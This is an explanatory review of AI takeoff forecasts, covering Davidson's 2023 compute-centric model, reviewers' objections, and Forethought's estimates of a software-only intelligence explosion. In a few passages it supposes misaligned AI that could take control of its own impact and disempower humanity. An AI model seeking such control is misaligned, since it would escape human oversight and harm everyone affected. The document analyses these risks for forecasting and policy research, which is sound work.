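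Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) that the gold medal reflected better reliability more than any new ability. The five problems that the systems solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and AI had already been performing at about that level. The sixth was exceptionally hard, one of only three so difficult since 2000, and Epoch AI concluded that failure on it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. If Epoch AI is right, AI reached the medal threshold in 2025 through a small improvement, as Christiano's general picture would predict, but several years earlier than he thought likely.

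## Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff, 2023

In 2021 Yudkowsky didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used effective compute, which is the physical computation that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He built an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, of how fast effective compute would grow as AI took over more of the work of improving AI. In the median simulation, AI went from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it in about three years, without any jump.

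Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy. He released a draft in January 2023 and published the summary in June, so the report's forecasts date from around the release of GPT-4.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in a worker's head, such as a plumber working out why a pipe leaks. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could adapt their work to it within a year. AI can automate the task only if there are also enough chips to run copies in place of everyone who does it.

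These milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He estimated that the AI of early 2023 could automate less than 1% of the work. He thought AI at the end point could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

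Davidson's takeoff ends at roughly human-level AI, where Bostrom's starts. Davidson chose the earlier interval because he thought the main disagreement about takeoff was over the time between hugely useful AI and human-level AI. Christiano had argued that hugely useful AI would come first, and Davidson tried to estimate by how many years.

Davidson estimates how long takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

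### The distance

The framework extends Bio Anchors, Cotra's earlier forecast, which used comparisons with biological systems to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median for AGI was 10³⁶ operations, a trillion times the roughly 10²⁴ used in the largest training runs when he wrote. He treats better algorithms as reducing the computation needed, so if algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten. He also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging the current kind of system, without a new paradigm.

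The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains the distance with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each patch of a landscape is a cognitive task. Its area is the task's economic value, and its height is how hard the task is for AI. As AI improves, water rises over the land. Takeoff begins when a fifth of the land is under water and ends when the highest peak goes under. Davidson calls the rise in between the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

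| Evidence | Size of the gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| AGI needs about 10³⁶ operations, and 10²⁷ wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |
| Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and crossing the gap may take two such steps | About 5 |
| Short tasks may be enough to train AI for 20% of the work, while the rest may require training on month-long tasks | More than 5 |
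| Bigger brains go with higher intelligence in humans and other animals | About 2 |
| Automating part of a job may be almost as hard as automating all of it | Smaller |

The brain estimate starts from data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain goes with about five more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically". A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training, or two orders of magnitude more, because it would also learn from more data. The comparison with chimpanzees gives a smaller figure, because humans have about three times as many synapses and an AI model three times as large might need only ten times as much training.

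An external reviewer raised a good objection to this evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, so a scaled-up chimpanzee would overtake us at nearly everything at once. AI has a different design and can be superhuman at some tasks while very poor at others. Brain comparisons miss this unevenness, so they give only a minimum size for the gap. The reviewer thought Davidson should use the largest of several such minimums instead of averaging them, as he seemed to do. Davidson accepted that brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths and gave this as a reason why takeoff might last more than five years. If the reviewer is right, four orders of magnitude is probably too low.

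The difficulty of partial automation is a reason to expect a faster takeoff. Davidson notes in his January post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that employers design most jobs for one person who knows the whole context. Businesses can reorganise so that a machine does a fifth of the work, but this typically takes decades, which is too long for a takeoff of a few years. An AI would then have to fit into jobs as they are, and one that can do so may be nearly capable enough to do the whole job.

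### The speed

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar, and dollars spent, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. In an example from the full report, spending grows at 30% a year, and operations per dollar and software efficiency at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110%, which triples it every year, and crosses a gap of six orders of magnitude in about 13 years.

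Davidson estimated how each quantity would grow once the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumed would happen when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks.

- **Software.** Each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so his estimate of r was 1.25. He expected cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year, which gives 31% growth in software efficiency, or a doubling every 2.2 years.
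- **Chips.** Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. But decades of past spending make the cumulative total slow to grow, so he expected chip efficiency to double only every three years at first and then to speed up.
- **Spending.** He expected world spending on AI computation to double every three years or so. The share of it that goes into the largest training run could triple every year until it reached a limit.

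The share of the world's chips used in one training run can rise very fast, but not for long. In early 2023 Davidson thought it could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would be left by 2030. While the share is rising, effective compute grows about fivefold a year. Afterwards it grows about two and a half times a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and a rising share covers one of them, the other three take most of the time, and takeoff lasts about eight years. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts two or three years. So takeoff can be very short even in a model with no jumps, if the gap is small and a developer can cross most of it by using far more of the world's existing chips.

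The eight-year figure assumes that people do all the research. Davidson then refined it in several steps.

| Estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with more realistic human investment, still no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automating research and production | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations | About 4 years |
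| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

The rise to 12 years comes from bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out. For the last two rows, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing each parameter at random between a cautious and an aggressive value. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many cases that combined a large gap with an easily built AGI, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

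### What automation adds

Automation has the largest effect in the table. This effect follows from a standard economic formula in which total output depends on many tasks, and a parameter ρ sets how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson used ρ = −0.5, so a shortage of any task limits total output.

If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour as before. If AI does as much work on each automated task, total output also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). But there may be far more AI workers than people. If they do an unlimited amount of work on the automated tasks, only the human tasks limit output, and it rises by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3.

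| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Every halving of the tasks left to people doubles the smallest gain and multiplies the largest by eight. If the automated share rises by five percentage points a year, the smallest gain takes ten years to double the first time, as automation goes from nothing to 50%, and five years to double again. Once AI does 90% of the tasks, the next doubling takes one year. A steady rise in automation therefore increases output faster and faster.

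The same formula applies to research if output means research done per year. In the January post, Davidson guessed that AI would speed up AI research by about 1.3 times if it automated 20% of the cognitive tasks involved, and by about 1.8 times at 40%. These guesses are only a little above the minimum gains for those shares, which are 1.25 and 1.67 times.

In the project from Christiano's essay, AI does 99 of the 100 steps and a person needs a week for the last one. In Davidson's model, everyone who did the other 99 steps moves to the last one, so the project runs at least 100 times as fast even before AI learns that step. The model therefore supports Christiano's claim that people can leave the process without a sudden jump in speed. But it assumes that all researchers can switch at once to whatever AI still can't do, and that a hundred people can usefully share a step that one person did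 before.

At 100% the formula divides by zero. The full model avoids this by giving a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that if AI did all cognitive work, with unlimited copies but no extra equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. The largest gains in the table therefore require more machines. Software research is similarly limited by the computation available for experiments, though how tightly is still disputed. The gains in research speed are also temporary, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

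In the simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition derives the same figure from a one-line model, in which d is the fraction of the distance still to cross and falls from 1 to 0. Without automation, the speed is always 1. With automation, it is 1/d, so progress is ten times as fast when a tenth of the distance is left. Crossing the last fraction f then takes f²/2 units of time instead of f, which is 2/f times as fast. Takeoff from 20% to 100% covers the last 0.8 of the distance, so it is 2/0.8, or 2.5, times as fast.

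In the toy model, if tasks are spread evenly along the distance and takeoff would last 12 years without automation, it lasts 4.8 years with automation. Going from 20% to 60% of tasks takes 3.6 years, going from 60% to 90% takes just over a year, and the last 10% takes 27 days. In reality, limits on equipment and computation would stretch the final stage, though someone watching from outside might still find it sudden.

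### The forecasts of 2023

Davidson's own forecast differed from the model's output. The table compares the two by the number of years from 20% to 100% automation. The AI research columns cover only cognitive tasks in software and hardware research. The model's figures are conditional on full automation by 2100.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Whole economy, model | Whole economy, Davidson | AI research, model | AI research, Davidson |
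|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump in a way the model can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI in research and moving people to new work. The two changes nearly cancel at the median.

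Takeoff could be very short without discontinuous jumps in AI progress. In January 2023, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five years, even if progress was continuous. He agreed with Christiano that takeoff would probably be continuous, but disagreed that this made it slow.

Takeoff here means the time AI takes to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%. It lasts longer in AI research than in the whole economy, even though AI will probably automate research first. Davidson thought AI might already do 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of those in the whole economy. Most of the first half of research automation, when AI gives only modest help, would then happen before the economy reaches 20%. Research has already sped up by that point, so the economy goes from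 20% to 100% in less time.

The results are sensitive to how hard AGI is to build. If the median requirement is 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff falls from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2033 or 2034. An easier AGI leaves less room for a large gap, and it arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. When the difficulty stays the same and only the gap changes, a shorter takeoff goes with later automation; Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

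Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model. AI able to add $10 trillion a year to world output would attract far more investment than the roughly $120 billion a year then going into chip research and AI software. That money, and help from AI itself, would speed up progress that was already fast. Getting from AI that can do 20% of the work to AGI would take more than a decade only if AGI were far harder to build, and Davidson had to assume that training it would take at least 10³⁸ operations to get that result. This is probably the clearest argument for why someone with a continuous view would expect rapid change, though it depends on the model's assumption that investors and governments would respond strongly.

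Davidson also applied Christiano's output test, comparing how many times longer each doubling of world output takes than the next one. Christiano's threshold for a fast takeoff corresponds to a ratio of about four, and in 2017 he had expected ratios of about two. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two, and he gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above eight. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between two and three, and the five since 1913 had ratios below two. Davidson's central forecast was therefore close to Christiano's threshold for a fast takeoff.

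These figures for output leave out delays in putting AI to work. Davidson distinguished the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. If AI did what its developers intended, he thought it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because of regulation, resistance from workers and caution. If it didn't, its impact could grow faster than its capabilities once the systems realised they could take control. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. Davidson therefore considered Yudkowsky's picture of an economy that looks normal until the end possible but unlikely.

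### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to slow down. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year through human effort alone. He expected AGI to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold, so that the first doubling would take a month or less.

Alexander quotes a worked example of the calculation behind this. If 20,000 good researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose diminishing returns make a doubling 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so that the next one takes 4 million researcher-years. Suppose also that training AGI took 10³² operations over four months, and that developers then give a tenth of that computing power to AGIs doing software research. If each copy needs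 10¹⁶ operations a second, they can run about 100 million copies. With no waste, the copies would finish 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson estimated about a month.

The number of AGI copies that could be run depends on the training requirement, and Davidson warned that if AGI took less than 10²⁸ operations to train, there might not be enough copies to speed up research much. He also warned that software might be much harder to improve by then, or that progress might have to wait for experiments and months-long training runs. He still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI.

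Davidson gave about a 65% chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AGIs improve software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Christiano had called much the same scenario coherent but rather unlikely in 2021. Both held the continuous view, so by 2023 someone in that camp thought an explosion after AGI was more likely than not. An r of 1.25 implies that software progress accelerates on a fixed number of chips, unless experiments become the bottleneck.

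Progress in the model eventually levels off. Davidson told Alexander that this was partly because hardware and software approach physical limits, and partly because he hadn't modelled robots building more robots and more chips.

### The assumption of continuity

The report's biggest assumption is that capabilities improve continuously as developers use more computation and do more research. Davidson assumes away the possibility that a new kind of AI will make computation much less important, so his model has little bearing on the views of people who expect that. He gave about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once.

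Davidson looked for the strongest version of the argument from human evolution. Christiano had replied to that argument that evolution never optimised for technological skill, so a sudden gain in that skill proves little. Davidson imagined a version of evolution that does optimise for a useful skill, such as speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident it produces humans, who run slowly but build cars and rockets. The jump then happens in the very skill being optimised, so Christiano's reply no longer works.

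Davidson thought the evolution analogy was worth a small update. He judged the evidence two or three times as likely if AI is heading for a jump as if it isn't. Nobody has seen the imagined evolution, it would be a single case, and a research field with many people trying many methods differs from a single blind process. That seems a fair answer to the analogy. It doesn't address the more general suspicion, among people who expect a discontinuity, that an insight is missing, and the 6% is a judgement that no part of the model supports.

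Davidson also argued that his model had more in common with Yudkowsky's theory than people might expect. He described the model as a way to quantify *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's essay on the returns to investing in smarter minds. As Davidson reads it, Yudkowsky doesn't argue in the essay that takeoff would last weeks rather than years.

### Criticism of the model

The reviewer who objected to the evidence for the gap also thought takeoff could come much sooner and faster than Davidson's model allows. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, had recently made existing models much better at some problems. The reviewer thought one more trick of that kind might be enough to reach AGI within a few years. Davidson's model treats all software progress as doing the same thing with less computation, which poorly describes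 a method that gives a language model a new way of working.

The reviewer also objected that the model multiplies computation by software efficiency, so in the model an algorithm that is twice as good at one scale is twice as good at every scale. The reviewer cited measurements in which transformers, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older design as computation increased. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, the model would understate the value of that single improvement by a factor of about 150.

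The reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did if the model was broadly right and the reviewer's doubts about tricks were wrong, because the gap was probably larger. Both criticisms are plausible, but one implies a faster takeoff and the other a slower one, so they support a wide range more than a different median. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years.

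Another weakness is how the model spaces tasks by difficulty. Its code calculates the computation needed for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the size of the gap. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, but that AI capable of 20% of tasks is no harder to train than before. The code then also cuts the computation needed to automate the easiest 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, although nothing in the new belief implies that. This brings the "wake-up" in investment forward.

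Trent Kannegieter (2023), in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gave five reasons for expecting AGI later than the model predicted. AI-generated text might pollute the data that models learn from. Systems like those of 2020 might lack the abstract reasoning that many jobs need. Automation might raise economic growth less than the model assumes, leaving less money for research. Adding researchers might produce less extra progress, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the best chips for about 20 months. The argument about reasoning has held up worst, since AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though that result doesn't settle whether AI is reliable in safety-critical jobs.

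Davidson agreed that data quality could be a problem, but he thought AI-generated text might eventually be better for training than random text from the internet. The sharpest disagreement was over how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The model raises research effort to a power below one because work done in parallel is less efficient. With a power of 0.7, twice as many researchers make 1.6 times as much progress. Kannegieter lowered the power to 0.1, so that twice as many researchers make only 1.07 times as much progress, and the date of full automation in the best-guess scenario moved from 2040 to 2045.

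A commenter objected that the penalty shouldn't apply to AI that does the coding for existing researchers. If coding is half their work, automating it doubles each researcher's speed without adding any researchers. This is a good objection for early automation, but it is weaker for full automation, when millions of copies would be working in parallel. Alexander's impression was that parameters strict enough to prevent an intelligence explosion didn't match what economists observe. Nearly all of Kannegieter's arguments are about when AGI will arrive, and they have much less bearing on how long takeoff lasts once it starts.

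Davidson's list of what his model leaves out includes data, delays in deploying AI, and delays in moving people to new jobs. He expected the delays to matter less in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulators and no wary customers. He told critics that AI might replace every truck driver and leave them out of work for a while, but he didn't expect it to take over a whole job within AI research in the same way. Since most of the acceleration comes from research, he thought modeling retraining better would change the results little.

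He conceded that another omission was a "significant weakness". The model doesn't represent companies deciding how much to invest in research and training based on the profit they expect. It assumes instead that spending rises faster after wake-up. Epoch AI tried to fill this gap with a later model, GATE. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, thought it better represented how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories.

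The assumption about investment was also the first to look out of date. The model put wake-up at around 2034, and by June 2023 Alexander thought this was far too late, though he doubted the world was yet on anything like a wartime footing. An early wake-up brings AGI closer but could also make takeoff longer, because developers would use up much of their room to increase their share of the world's chips before AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks.

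Davidson's later work shifted from the whole-economy model towards software. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk given in September 2023, Davidson (2024) called software progress a major driver of recent advances. He now counted prompting strategies as software, which partly answers the reviewer's complaint about tricks like chain-of-thought. By 2025, he and Eth were asking what would happen after full automation if the stock of chips stayed fixed. His 2023 report had covered the period after full automation only briefly.

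## Forethought's estimates of a software intelligence explosion, 2025 and 2026

In Davidson's 2023 model, spending, chips and software grow together. In 2025, Eth and Davidson modeled growth in software alone, holding the stock of chips fixed from the point of full automation.

Assuming a fixed supply of chips makes an intelligence explosion harder to achieve. If progress can still accelerate on existing chips, that weakens sceptics' common argument that AI can't improve itself very fast because chips take so long to design and make. Eth and Davidson expected the chip supply to keep growing, so they thought an intelligence explosion of some kind was more likely than a software-only one. They put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that people don't act to prevent it. They gave the range somewhat reluctantly, because they didn't want readers to fix on it.

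The software-only case also matters for regulation. Most proposals for governing AI would track chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Neither quantity would change if a company made its AI a thousand times more productive on the same chips.

### The automated workforce

Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies of a leading model that could run on its training chips to reach many millions, because that number grows as training runs get bigger. With 100 times as many chips, developers get the best results by training a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much data. Each copy then takes about ten times as much computation to run, so the chips can run ten times as many copies.

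The human workforce is small by comparison. Fourteen major AI conferences had 63,000 attendees in 2023. Since most researchers attend none of these in a given year, Eth and Davidson guessed that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were doing AI research. Very few of them work on the most advanced systems. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers are behind the biggest innovations. Automated researchers could also work around the clock, and one that had drawn up a research plan could copy itself to form a team that already understood the plan.

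Forethought's guess about the initial speed-up was modest for a workforce that large. Its researchers thought the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. For illustration, they used a one-month doubling time that counted new capabilities as well as efficiency.

Eth and Davidson chose six months as a compromise between two figures. Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. An informal study of prices found that the cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but that figure also reflects cheaper chips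 and thinner profit margins.

### Measuring the returns to research

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends mainly on r, the returns to research. Nobody can measure r for automated researchers yet, but we can estimate it from the record of human researchers, who already do the same work. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubles every nine months while cumulative research on it doubles every 12.6 months, r is 12.6 divided by 9, or 1.4.

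Eth and Davidson relied mostly on Epoch AI's estimates of this kind, and added their own very rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
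| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They gave the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, because it measures savings in computation and the field uses the same deep learning methods as language models. Its plausible range for r ran from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. If the typical author became less productive as more people joined the field, real effort grew more slowly than the head count and the true r is higher than estimated.

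The estimate for algorithms in general rests on much weaker evidence. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, but few of those programmers were working on better algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then made three corrections:

- Improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training. Anthropic had informally estimated that they were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, against 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. This could double r.
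- Efficiency figures mostly miss new capabilities, which might double r again.
- Researchers achieved all this progress while the computation available for experiments was growing rapidly. With a fixed stock of chips, r should be lower.

The first two corrections gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4, and the third lowered it to about 0.5 to 2. That range runs from half the threshold value of 1 to twice it, so it barely indicates whether the true value is above or below the threshold. A probability of 30% to 60% is about what one would expect. The corrections rest mostly on judgement, and they are as large as the disagreements between the measurements.

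*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a lower figure using data from an AI laboratory. It estimates that software grew at a rate of about 1.1, computation at 1.3 and research staff at 0.85. If computation has a weight of two thirds in research input and staff a weight of one third, total input grew at about 1.15, so r is just under 1. But if the stock of chips is fixed, only the staff can grow, and the returns to extra researchers alone are a third as large, or about 0.3, far below the threshold.

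The size of that last cut depends on how much a shortage of computation slows researchers. This can't be determined from past data, because staff and computation grew together. The article therefore proposes experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing their results. Such a trial would probably be more informative than another estimate from publication records.

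### From r to doubling times

Eth and Davidson's doubling times fit the formula that extended Christiano's series of 12, 6 and 3 months. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 1.35 at r = 0.7 and 0.63 at r = 3, as in their examples.

When the factor is below 1, the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by one minus the factor.

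The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Davidson's 2023 model penalizes parallel work with an exponent of 0.7, and applying that penalty here changes the factor to 2^(0.7 × (1/r − 1)).

| r | Each doubling time as a multiple of the last | Whole series, in first doublings | The multiple with a penalty for parallel work | Whole series with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
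| 1.25 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 0.91 | 10.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5.6 | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 3.3 |

If the first doubling takes a month, the whole series lasts about eight months at r = 1.25 and three and a half months at r = 2. Both are much longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. For the series to fit into two weeks at r = 2, the first doubling would have to take about four days.

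The starting pace can matter more than whether r is above 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows from the start, yet software doubles 30 times in the first year, which they count as about five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress, and the third about one. If r is 1.25 but the first doubling takes six months, software doubles only twice in the first year. This case would eventually overtake the one with r at 0.9, because its doubling times add up to just under four years, but the faster start would have transformed AI long before then.

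### How far the explosion could go

An explosion could not follow these series indefinitely, because r must fall. Eth and Davidson expect r to reach zero at the limit of what a given set of chips can do, where more research no longer helps.

Suppose r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling, and the first doubling takes a month. Under the formula, the doublings get shorter until the eleventh, which takes about three days and ends less than four months after the start. Then they lengthen again. The eighteenth takes about a month and a half, and the nineteenth would take nearly eight months. By the end of the eighteenth, software has improved about 260,000-fold in under seven months, and progress has almost stopped.

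How long r stays above 1 depends partly on how far the first automated researchers are from the limit. Eth and Davidson thought the distance was probably large. By a common estimate, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the 30 years it takes to raise and educate a productive adult. The largest AI training runs already used close to 10²⁶ operations in early 2025, and Eth and Davidson expected the first fully automated researchers to need far more. Matching the brain's efficiency at learning would therefore be an improvement of several orders of magnitude. They also saw no reason to treat the brain as a ceiling, since humans are probably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

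That argument shows that better algorithms are possible, but not that researchers could find them quickly or make them work on chips so unlike a brain. Evolution took a very long time to arrive at the brain's design.

Later in 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the explosion by simulating it many times with different starting speeds, returns and limits. They thought it about 60% likely that software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of AI progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, including the contribution of extra chips, although only the software improves in their scenario.

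The second figure is so much lower because, once progress is accelerating, going from three years of progress to ten depends mostly on r staying high enough for long enough. On Eth and Davidson's rough count, AI capacity was doubling about six times a year, with four doublings from software and two from hardware. Three years of progress is then 18 doublings, and ten years is 60. If r stayed at 1.25 and the first doubling took a month, the first 18 doublings would take about nine months, even with the penalty for parallel work, and the other 42 would take less than two more months. In the example with falling r, however, progress stalls at almost exactly three years' worth.

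The limit is also the input that Davidson and Houlden knew least about. They asked various people how much software might improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, then had reviewers check the answers. One reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements might exist, so they allowed for those too. Davidson later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. So the 20% is probably less reliable than the 60%.

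By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from this fact and argues that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Based on evidence it calls preliminary, it also argues that this could compress years of advances into months or less.

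### Retraining, data and the easy gains

The main training run for a leading AI model has typically taken months. If every improvement had to wait for a run that long, software couldn't double every few days, however many researchers worked on it.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of three to finish the next run in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of runs fits into eight months, or into 20 months if the figure is 90%. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to train better AI, so progress accelerates less than it otherwise would. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better software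 around the model, also need little or no training.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note that Forethought published in March 2025, Davidson concluded that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't prevent it. In his spreadsheet model, if the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes more than ten months, about three times as long as it would without retraining. If the run lasts 30 days, it takes more than seven months, about twice as long. Only very extreme assumptions gave shorter times.

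His simpler theoretical analysis found a smaller delay because it assumes that training runs have already become very short before the explosion begins. The spreadsheet seems safer to rely on, since developers may not have shortened their runs in advance. If its estimate is right, the three to eight months in the examples above would become most of a year or longer.

A shortage of good training data is another possible obstacle. Developers now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate tasks, or by building exercises in which AI has to reproduce software that people wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that these methods stop working once AI is better than the experts, and that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. It argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning,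 in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the result, as in board games or formal mathematics. Much of software research can be checked this way, because a computer can measure whether an algorithm trains a model with less computation. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to score, since the results may take weeks and depend on many other choices. So a lack of data might slow progress in research judgement while coding and optimisation improve quickly.

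Eth and Davidson also caution that their own estimates of r may be too high, even before accounting for any shortage of computing power for experiments. Over the past decade, each increase in computing power has let researchers try algorithms that only work at the new scale, so part of the measured progress may have come from finding the easy improvements at each scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would stay at one scale and might run out of easy improvements much faster. Nobody has good data on the size of this effect, because computing power has never stopped growing.

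Researchers might also make many of the easy improvements before AI research is fully automated. Eth and Davidson expected AI to speed up research considerably before then, which would leave fewer of them for the automated workforce to find.

The speed-up from full automation depends on how much research has already been done. Suppose the automated workforce does 100 times as much research a year as people used to. If the cumulative total is about what it would have been without AI, each doubling of software takes a hundredth of the time. If partial automation has already multiplied the total by ten, the next doubling needs ten times as much research, so the speed-up is only tenfold. In that case software would also be closer to its limit, so r may already have started to fall. Eth and Davidson agree that an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives.

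This objection weakens the case for a dramatic change on the day AI takes over the last human task. It has less effect on total progress, because the gains missing after full automation come before it instead. Progress reaches the same level more smoothly and over a longer period, much as Christiano expected in 2018.

### The growth theory of 2026

All of these estimates concern the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* compares it with two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more factories to make chips. The paper puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, against about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. The software loop is the least certain of the three, but it could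 run fastest because it doesn't require new hardware.

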